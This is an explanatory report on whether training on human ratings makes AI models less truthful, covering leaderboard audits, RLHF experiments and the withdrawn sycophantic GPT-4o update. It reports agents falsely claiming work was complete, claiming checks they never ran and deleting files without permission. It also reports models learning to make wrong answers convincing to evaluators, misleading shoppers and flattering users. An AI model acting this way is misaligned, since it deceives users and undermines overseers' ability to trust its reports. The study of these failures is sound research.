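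If errors were independent across claims, about half of five-claim Text answers and about 69% of ten-claim Search answers would contain at least one false claim. But errors probably cluster, because a model that misunderstands a question tends to get several things wrong at once. The true shares are therefore likely to be lower, but still far higher than the per-claim error rates of 13% and 11%.

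Because the score is an average over an answer's claims, a longer answer can contain more errors without scoring lower. An answer with 20 claims, two of them false, ties with an answer that has 10 claims, one of them false. Padding can even raise the score. An answer with one true claim and one false claim averages about 50%, and adding eight obvious truths raises that to about 90% without correcting the error. A developer could exploit this by tuning a model for the score, as developers can for votes. Voting would not necessarily prevent this, since voters tend to like longer answers.

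The average also counts all errors equally. A wrong date in a composer's biography lowers the score as much as a wrong dose of paracetamol. Arena calls its checking "very pedantic" and gives this as one reason for setting the weight at 25%. On its help page, Arena compares a very informative answer that is 90% true with a brief one that is 100% true, and suggests that people would prefer the second only when the stakes are extremely high. That is probably right for ordinary chats, but safety evaluations often concern high-stakes uses, so a weight that suits Arena's typical visitor may be too low for a hospital.

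Many errors fall outside the audit. The agents can check on the web whether a law exists, but not whether a model correctly summarised a contract that the user pasted in. Advice such as "you can wait until Monday to see a doctor" is arguably not a factual claim, though following it could hurt someone. Arena treats hallucination as broader than factual error for a similar reason. Its example is a model that writes "I ran all tests and they passed" when it ran none, which a web search could not reveal.

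### Citations and short answers

Arena's correlation compares whole models, so it does little to explain why voters miss errors. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) partly explains this. It analysed about 12,000 votes on answers from models with web search and found that people tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the cited pages did not support the claims they were cited for.

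Citations are meant to help readers check an answer, but checking takes time, and a voter who sees many links may assume that the answer is well researched. In that case, the number of links influences votes like the surface features in the previous section, except that it looks like evidence. The result is observational, and answers with more citations may also be better in other ways. Still, it would be hard to explain if most voters checked the links against the text.

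Arena's audit would catch only part of this problem. The agents check claims against credible web sources, which need not include the page the model cited. An answer that attaches an irrelevant link to a true claim could therefore get full marks for factuality. A reader who followed the link would find no support for the claim and could not tell from the page whether it was true.

Giskard, a French company that tests AI systems, concluded from its Phare benchmark in 2025 that a model's popularity with users does not guarantee resistance to hallucination. This agrees with Arena's later result but is much less informative than a correlation coefficient. One popular model that often hallucinates would be enough to support it, even if popular models were usually more accurate. The finding is therefore a reason not to trust the ranking blindly, but it doesn't show how much information the ranking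 contains.

Giskard also found in Phare that models hallucinated more when instructed to be brief, which complicates the idea that long answers are the problem. One likely reason is that correcting a false assumption takes space. If someone asks for a one-line explanation of why Einstein failed mathematics at school, a good answer has to say that he didn't, and perhaps where the story comes from. A model told to be brief may instead give a reason why he failed.

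Rewarding answers just for being short would therefore be a mistake. A fair comparison would give two models the same questions and count the false claims each one makes and the facts the user needed that each one leaves out. Arena's audit measures neither directly, though the votes presumably reflect some of the missing facts.

### Agents and the Alignment Index

Arena also launched a ranking of agents in June 2026. Agents are models that carry out tasks such as writing code or searching through files. The ranking is based on work sessions rather than pairwise votes. Arena assigns models to the sessions at random, records how each one goes and estimates how much the choice of model improves the result. Random assignment is a strength because it prevents users with easy tasks from all getting the same model.

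Three of the five original signals depend on the user's reaction. Arena checks whether the user finally approves or disapproves of the work, whether messages of praise outnumber complaints, and whether the user accepts the agent's response to a correction. The other two come from the computer's records and measure how quickly the agent recovers from a failed command and whether it tries to use a tool that does not exist. Arena calculates a ranking for each signal and averages the rankings.

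Users' reactions have the same weakness as votes when the user cannot see what went wrong. Arena describes a rare but consequential failure it calls "bluffing", in which an agent leaves part of a task undone and presents the result as complete. A deceived user may well press the approve button and thank the agent, and two of the five signals would then count the session as a success.

On 8 October 2026 Arena introduced a separate Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions. Alignment broadly means that an AI system does what its users and developers intend. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models, and Arena reports that scores are improving from one generation to the next. Even the best models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they had not run.

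These failures are much closer to what safety researchers worry about than factual errors such as a wrong height for the Eiffel Tower. The factuality audit also leaves out hallucinations like the false claims about checks. However, in its summary of the index, Arena does not specify who or what labels the behaviour, or whether user ratings enter the score. These details greatly affect what the index is evidence of. If trained reviewers or an AI system read the full record of each session, they can compare the agent's claims with the commands it ran. If the labels rely on complaints, an agent could improve its score by hiding its failures better.

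A November version of Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) ranks alignment separately from coding and other work. The coding ranking includes praise and complaints among its signals. The separate ranking suggests that Arena distinguishes alignment from user satisfaction, but it does not establish that the Alignment Index excludes ratings.

The number of sessions also limits what the index can detect. Ninety thousand sessions across 27 models is about 3,300 per model. A failure that happens once in a thousand sessions would appear about three times for an average model, too few to rank models on it. The index can probably compare common problems, such as overstated claims of success, more reliably than rare disasters.

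### Whether votes cause hallucination

Arena found a weak positive correlation between popularity and accuracy, with the more popular models slightly more accurate. This counts against the simplest version of the accusation in the previous section, that voters systematically favour models that make things up. If they did, and if this outweighed everything else they cared about, the most popular models would be less accurate than the others.

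We cannot infer from the correlation how people vote in individual battles, because each data point is a model. Voters might choose the more accurate answer only slightly more often than chance, or they might choose it often when the error is obvious and hardly ever when it is subtle. Arena has the votes and the fact-checks, so it could count how often the more accurate answer won and how this changes with the size of the gap in accuracy. Those results would be more useful than the correlation for deciding whether a vote is evidence of truthfulness.

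Nor does a positive correlation rule out that tuning for votes makes models less truthful. Newer models usually know more and are also more pleasant to use, and this alone would make popularity and accuracy rise together. Suppose that a company releases two generations of a model, each in a plain version and a version tuned for votes:

| Model | Score from votes | Score from factuality |
|---|---|---|
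| Old, plain | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Old, tuned | 1,030 | 980 |
| New, plain | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| New, tuned | 1,130 | 1,080 |

In these invented figures, tuning for votes lowers factuality by 20 points in both generations. But the correlation between the two scores is about 0.88 across the four models, because the new generation scores higher on both. An analyst who saw only the correlation would conclude that tuning for votes is compatible with accuracy.

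Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 does well with voters and badly on facts, but this doesn't show that human ratings caused its errors. Meta's models differ from OpenAI's in their training data, their size and probably their willingness to admit ignorance, and any of these could explain the errors on its own. Isolating the effect of the ratings requires a training experiment.

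## Experiments on whether training on ratings makes models less truthful

Researchers isolate the effect of ratings by comparing a model before and after training on them, so its size and original training data stay the same. The usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses a reward model.

### Faults that overall ratings barely register

The concern goes back at least to a 2023 study by Hosking and colleagues, in which refusals lowered overall ratings far more than factual errors did. Refusals also lowered ratings much more than inconsistency, meaning misrepresentation of what the user supplied, such as a summary that changes the facts of a news article. A model trained on these ratings would be penalized more for declining to answer than for getting a fact wrong.

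The crowdworkers also had trouble judging each fault separately. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt. The swap made the answer irrelevant but not false, yet crowdworkers reported more factual errors in swapped answers. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression first and judge the details by it. If so, asking raters a separate question about accuracy won't fully remove the influence of style.

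As well as assertiveness, the researchers varied complexity by secretly instructing models to write as if for a child or as an expert. When they checked the answers themselves, they found fewer factual errors in the complex ones, but crowdworkers reported about as many as usual. The cautious answers were probably more accurate partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Assertiveness made errors harder for crowdworkers to spot, and it also correlated strongly with the overall rating (0.68, compared with 0.53 for complexity), though this may be because better answers sound more assured.

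Their evidence on training is much weaker. At the same quality rating, answers from Meta's Llama 2 13B were more assertive than answers from Cohere's Command 52B. Meta had used RLHF, but Command had also learned from preference scores by another method, so the comparison lacks a model that wasn't trained on ratings. The two models also differ in size and data, and two of the three researchers worked at Cohere. The result justifies a controlled experiment, but it is little evidence that training on ratings made Llama 2 more assertive.

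### Wrong answers that convince people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on ratings makes models less truthful, using two tasks that have an answer key. In the reading task, a model picks one of two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argues for its choice. In the programming task, it writes a Python program. The program counts as correct if it passes all of the benchmark's tests, 34 on average.

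The researchers used two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a third, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. People in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own. The substitute agreed with human verdicts almost as well as people agreed with each other.

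The researchers then hired people to judge the answers. Thirty-five readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question and could see the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program and could run it. None of the judges knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

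| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval, the share of answers that people judged correct, rose in all three settings, while the share that were actually correct barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it measures how convincing the wrong answers were. In the first setting, people's judgments after training were right less than half the time.

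The trained model was better at defending a wrong answer. Before training, it sometimes began by arguing for answer A and ended by arguing for B, and its invented evidence was often irrelevant. Afterwards it kept to one answer and supported it with plausible statistics. Its programs became harder to read, and faulty ones could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs (558 seconds, up from 540), so they hadn't become lazier.

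As a control, Wen and colleagues trained a model with a reward based on the answer key. Its accuracy improved, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made wrong answers more convincing.

### A replication that failed

Much of the reading result may come from a fault in the set-up. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the published code and found that it cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. According to a check with GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models were not given the story at all. Training could therefore hardly teach the model to answer correctly, though it could still teach it to sound correct.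 Chandna and colleagues had become suspicious because their trained copies gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. In the original experiment, accuracy had fallen from about 52% to about 50%, which is chance for a two-option question.

They repeated the experiment for the general-preference reward model, this time using the newer Llama 3.1, giving the full story to both the model and the reward model, and having the model reason step by step before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the gain. Even with the cut stories, accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, so the original decline apparently also depended on the older model or the way it answered.

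Wen and colleagues reply in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They point out that popular training software often cuts long inputs, and that they withheld the story from the reward model because real people can't check a long text for every answer. The second point is somewhat convincing, since few Arena voters are likely to read a long source before they vote. The first is weaker, because results from a model that never saw the story are little evidence of how ratings affect a model that did.

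The critique is also limited because Chandna and colleagues hired no evaluators, so they can't say whether the remaining wrong answers had become more convincing. Suppose the share of wrong answers that people accepted had risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original study. Before training, 51% of answers were wrong, so people would have accepted wrong answers in about 24% of all cases. After training, 28% were wrong, so that figure would have fallen to about 20%, even though each wrong answer would have been harder to catch.

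The programming result has held up better. The experiment's code also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect. However, the reward came from automated tests that imitated careless checking, so the result is not direct evidence about training on ratings.

### Reward models prefer stated confidence

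Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, looked for a bias in the reward model. They took two copies of the same answer and added a line to each stating its confidence on a scale from 0 to 10, using a random number from 7 to 10 for one copy and from 0 to 3 for the other. The reward models consistently scored the confident copy higher, even when the answer was the worse one of its original pair. The copies were otherwise identical, so the preference must come from the stated confidence. Arena's style control, by contrast, can't rule out that longer answers win because they are better.

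Models also reported high confidence more often after RLHF. The effect on calibration, meaning the match between stated confidence and accuracy, is less clear than Leng and colleagues suggest when they write that ordinary RLHF made it worse. In their results for Llama 3 8B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank in nine of twelve comparisons. For Mistral 7B, it grew in most comparisons, but usually by less than one percentage point.

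The gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy can shrink just because the model gets more answers right. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama's accuracy with step-by-step reasoning rose from 55% to 74%, and the gap fell from 44 points to 26. A model that always claimed complete certainty would have had gaps of 45 and 26. Llama's improvement therefore came almost entirely from higher accuracy, and its stated confidence still hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

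Leng and colleagues reduced the bias without collecting new ratings. They trained the reward model further, to give higher scores to high confidence on the better answer of each pair and to low confidence on the worse one. Calibration improved, and scores on general chat benchmarks stayed about the same. But the method depends on the better-rated answer deserving the confidence. If raters had preferred a false answer, the extra training would teach the reward model to give higher scores to confident versions of that answer.

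### False claims about a product the model knows

A model may also contradict information that it has. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, used a simulated shop in which an assistant recommends products. The shopper wants a certain feature, such as 5G on a phone, but can see only the prices. The assistant also has product data, which for the cheapest item confirm the feature, rule it out or leave it open. The researchers compared Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF for immediate user satisfaction:

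| Product data on the feature | Model claims the feature, before | Model claims the feature, after |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Left open | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Ruled out | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The title uses "bullshit" in the sense of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, as speech that is indifferent to the truth. To measure this, Liang and colleagues ask the model in multiple-choice form whether a statement is true and record the probability it gives. They then compute

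Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between that probability and whether the model asserts the statement to the user. A model that says yes to everything scores close to 1. An honest model scores close to 0, and so does a consistent liar, because the liar's claims also depend on what it takes to be true. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF. The model's multiple-choice answers changed much less than its claims to shoppers, so the training mainly affected what it reported and not what it knew.

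Shoppers' decisions suffered most from paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, such as praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. In a regression on the value shoppers got from their purchases, the loss associated with paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89. A fact-check like Arena's could miss paltering because every claim would be true.

Liang and colleagues designed the shop so that honest answers would often disappoint the customer, and the effect was much smaller elsewhere. Across 2,400 broader advice scenarios, four kinds of misleading language rose by roughly 8% to 10%, compared with 27% to 58% in the shop. A language model did the labelling, and people who labelled a sample agreed little with one another on these categories. It is much easier to tell whether an assistant said that a phone has 5G, so the figures in the table are more reliable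 than the broader ones.

### Guessing without any raters

Hallucination can also be explained without reference to human preferences. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) starts with pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Producing only valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them, because anyone could use a model that did so to test whether a statement is valid, by checking whether the model gives it a high probability. Where validity is hard to recognise, a model that imitates text well will therefore make errors. Under the paper's assumptions, its error rate is at least about twice the error rate of that test.

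Birthdays are a good example, since they follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage it. If a test gives one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its scale may rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts. WildBench's makers also cite its agreement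 with Arena votes, so human taste may have influenced it.

Their remedy is to tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess then earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, the deduction is 3 points (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake). A model that is 60% sure would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it should abstain.

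The argument shows that common tests reward guessing, but not how much of any model's hallucination comes from that reward. It also applies to ratings, because raters who penalize refusals more than errors reward guessing too.

### Observations that would separate the two explanations

Exams and raters can both reward a guess, but they differ in how much they reward being right. Let s be the probability that a rater sees an error, and suppose that the rater approves every answer in which they see none. They then approve a guess with probability

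1 − s(1 − p)

An exam with a complete answer key catches every error (s = 1), so its average score is p. If a model improves p from 30% to 90%, its exam score rises by 60 percentage points, but its approval from a rater who sees only 20% of errors rises by 12 points, from 86% to 98%. The exam rewards guessing, but it rewards knowledge far more. The rater's approval provides only a weak incentive to learn the answer and some incentive to make errors harder to see.

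The two explanations therefore lead to different predictions about claims that contradict information the model has. A guess can earn exam marks only when it might be right. In the simulated shop, the rise in claims about features that the data left open fits either explanation. The rise from 11.8% to 67.9% for features that the data ruled out is hard to explain as guessing, because the assistant had the answer.

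A model's wording can also help show whether exams or ratings made it less truthful. If an exam checks only the final answer, the model gains nothing from sounding certain or inventing a supporting quotation. More persuasive defences of the same wrong answers would therefore suggest that ratings were the cause, while more attempts at hard questions would suggest exams. The reading experiment found more persuasive defences, but it used shortened stories, so it is weak evidence about normal training.

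A direct test would train three copies of one model on the same questions and allow each to abstain. The first would receive ordinary exam marks, the second exam marks with a penalty for errors, and the third human ratings. If ordinary exam marks encourage models to invent answers, the first copy should invent more than the second. If ratings do additional harm, people should find the third copy's wrong answers more convincing than the first copy's. Wen and colleagues' control with the answer key comes closest, but their reading model had to choose an answer every time, so the experiment did not measure willingness to abstain.

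### When raters can check the answer

Preference training can also make models more truthful. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work, including a 2022 paper by Ouyang and colleagues, in which RLHF and related methods reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions in model outputs. Raters probably recognise these more easily than a wrong birthday, because many people have heard the correct version. In the failed replication, training towards a reward model of human preferences also improved accuracy once the reward model had access to the story.

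Another approach is to delay the rating. *RLHS* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the researchers behind *Machine Bullshit*, showed evaluators a simulation of the consequences of a model's advice before they rated it. In a simulated shop, for example, they might learn that the phone lacks 5G. The evaluators still gave preference ratings, but they knew more when they gave them. In simulations and in experiments with people, models trained on this delayed feedback served users better than models trained on immediate feedback, and satisfaction stayed high.

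Telling raters to be careful may achieve little if the reward model doesn't receive the material they checked. In Wen and colleagues' study, one of the two reward models for the reading task was trained on ratings from people who were told to do their best and had no time limit. But it received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story, so it could learn what good arguments tend to sound like and not whether the story supported them. People's acceptance of wrong answers still rose from 41% to 65%. None of these experiments compared raters told to check facts with otherwise identical raters who weren't, so they don't show the effect of the instruction alone.

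We should therefore expect training on ratings to make a model less truthful when a false answer is more pleasing than the honest one and the rater, or the reward model standing in for the rater, can't detect the error at the time of rating. False answers are often more pleasing when the honest answer is "no" or "I don't know". The risk is greater if the model has no honest way to earn the same reward, for example because it lacks the necessary information or because a product lacks the feature the customer wants. If raters can detect the errors and the model can correct them, the same training should make it more accurate.

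The size of the effect in current systems is uncertain. Wen et al., Leng et al. and Liang et al. trained models from 2023 and 2024 with seven or eight billion parameters, and Chandna et al. used Llama 3.1, also from 2024. A more capable model can get more reward by being right, so bluffing is less necessary, but people may find its remaining errors harder to spot.

Who gives the ratings also matters. Chandna and colleagues doubt that the reading experiment shows much about training on paid annotators' ratings, but they accept that companies have produced misleading models by optimising for user feedback. A company can give annotators sources, time and a reason to check answers, whereas users who press thumbs-up at the end of a chat, as many did for the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025, often know little more than whether they liked the answer.

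## The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which users rated well and OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with or flattered users at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a case Bloomberg reported in which a user posing as someone with an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

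Before releasing the update, OpenAI tried it on a small number of ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users, and they seemed to like it. After the release, the company monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

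### Thumbs-up as a reward

OpenAI trains its chat models with several rewards. These cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's published rules for how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The weight of each reward influences how the model behaves. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included fresher data and changes to memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations.

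OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check. It doesn't describe that signal, but an example with invented numbers shows how a new reward can weaken an old one. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the reward from users' thumbs is 0.5 for the honest answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. If the thumbs have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the honest answer leads by

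0.2 × (1 − w) − 0.4 × w = 0.2 − 0.6w

so the flattering answer earns more once w exceeds one third. The primary signal still favours honesty as much as before, but it now counts for less.

By the same arithmetic, changes that look harmless one at a time can do harm together. With w at 0.2, the honest answer still leads by 0.08. Suppose another change, such as a new use of memory, would by itself cut the original lead from 0.2 to 0.1. A developer who tested each change separately would find the honest answer ahead both times, but with both changes it would trail by 0.02. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them, and it reports that each part of the April update had looked beneficial on its own.

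OpenAI knows that it added the thumbs reward, but it is inferring what the reward did. It calls its account an "early assessment", writes that the changes "may have played a part", and considers it likely that user feedback amplified the shift. Its shorter first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was less cautious and attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither post compares the update with a copy trained without the thumbs reward, which would be the obvious way to measure the reward's effect. The evidence on memory is weaker still, since OpenAI saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

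The inference is plausible because other researchers had already linked sycophancy to ratings. A 2024 Anthropic paper, quoted in Fortune (2026), describes sycophancy as a general behaviour of AI assistants, "likely driven in part by human preference judgments". That claim is tentative, and even if it is true of assistants in general, it does not establish how much the thumbs reward contributed to what went wrong in April.

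### The evidence before launch

OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about how the update behaved, and lacked a fourth:

| Evidence | Result before launch | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good, including on behaviour | Not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update | Lacked a detailed measure of sycophancy |
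| Expert testers' impressions | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off | Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| A test for sycophancy | None | Related research had not yet become part of the launch process |

In an A/B test, a company gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of users who still have the old one. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The expert testers talk to the model and judge whether it seems helpful and respectful. Some of them were more concerned about the change in tone and style than about sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

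OpenAI also runs safety evaluations that can block a launch. These mostly covered malicious users seeking harmful help and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health, so a model that encouraged a sincere user's bad decision could pass most of them. OpenAI was extending its tests to hallucination and deception, but had used those results more to track progress than to block a release.

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because some testers had a vague feeling that something was wrong. It launched the update because the users who tried it had responded well. Willison considers this the biggest mistake, since OpenAI used the test results to overrule the people whose job was to notice what the tests missed. The decision is understandable, because it is hard to weigh a fault that a tester can't name against a measured improvement. But the A/B test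 was weaker evidence than it looked, because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which training had just started to use as a reward signal. A model trained this way should get more approval in the test whether it has become more helpful or more flattering, so the test could not show which had happened.

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. These changes address the gap in the table. In its first post, OpenAI had promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily and to let users choose among several default personalities. These measures are less convincing as a remedy for sycophancy,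 because users may choose a flattering model or stay satisfied with one for a long time.

### A fault that raises the rating

In the first section's invented example, raters who notice the error vote against the false answer, but most miss it, so the false answer wins. Sycophancy is harder to correct because the harmful part of the answer is often what the rater likes. Someone who asks whether they treated a friend badly may fully understand the reply and still give it a thumbs-up because it takes their side.

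In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in Science, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. In one post, which The Decoder quotes, someone asks about hanging their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human answer explained that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the poster's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

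The GPT-4o version in this test dates from November 2024, five months before the withdrawn update. Its sycophancy therefore cannot come from the reward that OpenAI added in April, although it might come from earlier training on ratings.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts where the forum had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. They read a reply that either affirmed the poster's behaviour or agreed with the forum. One of these experiments also varied the tone of the reply, and the other varied whether participants believed that a person or an AI had written it. The journal version added this last experiment to the two in the preprint, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) released under the same title.

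In the remaining experiment, each participant recalled a real conflict from their own life and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds of chat. The model had hidden instructions to treat the participant's actions either as justified and morally acceptable or as the opposite. The affirming version endorsed participants' actions about as often as commercial models do.

The table gives the estimated effect of affirming rather than disapproving replies, on scales from 1 to 7:

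| Measure | Written reply, tone varied (804 people) | Written reply, stated source varied (801) | Live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Affirming replies made people surer of themselves and less willing to apologise or change, and people rated these replies as better advice. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an affirming one. This is the closest the study comes to measuring behaviour, though the researchers call the analysis exploratory.

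The gap in quality ratings looks small on a seven-point scale but would matter on a leaderboard. A rough calculation from the reported interval suggests that a randomly chosen participant from the affirming live chats would give a higher rating than one from the disapproving chats about 59% of the time. If people voted for the affirming version over the disapproving one at that rate, it would lead by about 63 points on Arena's scale.

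Participants often called the affirming model objective, fair or honest. In the preprint, they mentioned objectivity equally often for both versions, so they apparently didn't recognise the affirmation as flattery. A warmer tone did not change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, so making the model sound more formal would probably not remove the effect of its affirmation. Believing that an AI had written the reply did not change these outcomes either, although people then trusted the reply less and rated its quality lower.

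The experiments had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from the disapproving replies, which may have made people more contrite and also annoyed them into giving lower ratings. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. That is a reasonable explanation for leaving the condition out, but the effects of approval and disapproval still can't be separated. In the live chats, nobody had judged who was at fault in the participants' real conflicts, and the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous ones, so some participants may have been right to feel justified. The live chats are better evidence that affirmation affects people with a personal stake, but the written scenarios better support the claim that it misleads people, because a crowd had already judged who was at fault in them.

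Only the user rates the answer, but it can also hurt the other person in the conflict, such as a sister the user decides not to apologise to. Delaying the rating may not help much either. The customer in the previous section's simulated shop eventually learns that the phone lacks 5G, but someone who never apologises may not learn what an apology would have changed.

Users helped expose the April update by complaining publicly that the model had become sycophantic. This is consistent with the claim that their approval cannot reveal this fault, because they described the problem in words, which thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings don't capture. Extreme flattery is also easier to spot than a reply like the one about the rubbish. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people's preferences may shift once they can see that a model is being sycophantic, but they did not test this.

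### What users missed about GPT-4o

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, and many users objected. Surge AI describes complaints that GPT-5 seemed stiff and robotic, while GPT-4o was more personable and engaging. OpenAI had already withdrawn the April update, so these users were not asking for that version. OpenAI temporarily brought GPT-4o back for paying users and made GPT-5 warmer, with small touches such as "Good question". In its announcement, quoted in the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, OpenAI claimed that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy.

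The protests resumed in early 2026 under the hashtag #keep4o, when OpenAI announced that it would retire the model. Many users felt the newer models lacked its empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, using 14 scripted conversations on subjects such as grief, panic attacks, self-harm and attachment to an AI companion. A clinical psychologist wrote the user's ten messages in each conversation. The researchers ran each script five times with GPT-4o, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, which gave them 2,100 answers to score.

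| Average score out of 10 | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were not statistically significant. The newer models were better at recognising that someone was in danger, but also more likely to give advice that the scoring rules reserve for professionals. The result the researchers consider most critical for safety came from a conversation with a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm. GPT-4o's average score fell to 3.6 in the second and third turns, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8, though each figure comes from only five runs.

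If these scores are right, people's fondness for GPT-4o was a poor guide to how it would respond in a crisis. A user in distress can't easily notice that the model has missed a warning sign, and may prefer a conversation that doesn't turn to emergency help. But GPT-4o was also the most cautious of the three models with advice, so the model users were attached to was not less safe in every respect.

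Keeman and Keeman offer two explanations for the complaints. GPT-4o's answers varied more than GPT-5-mini's, and people may remember the unusually good ones. Users may also have taken GPT-4o's steady refusal to give medical advice as a sign of care. Neither explanation has much support yet. The study had no human participants, and o4-mini wasn't popular even though its empathy scores varied more than GPT-4o's. The researchers answer that few people used o4-mini for conversation, which may be true but leaves the first explanation untested.

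The finding on empathy is also less secure than the title suggests. A language model judge did all the scoring, on a platform that belongs to the first author's company, and the researchers had not yet compared its scores with those of human clinicians. All three models averaged close to 9 out of 10 for empathy, which left little room for a difference to show. The scoring rules count validation as part of empathy, so the judge might have scored flattering answers as empathetic. The study also tested GPT-5-mini through OpenAI's API, while many of the complaints concerned larger models in ChatGPT. The judge may have missed a real change in warmth, or users may have reacted to a change in style that has little to do with empathy.

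### Tests for sycophancy in system cards

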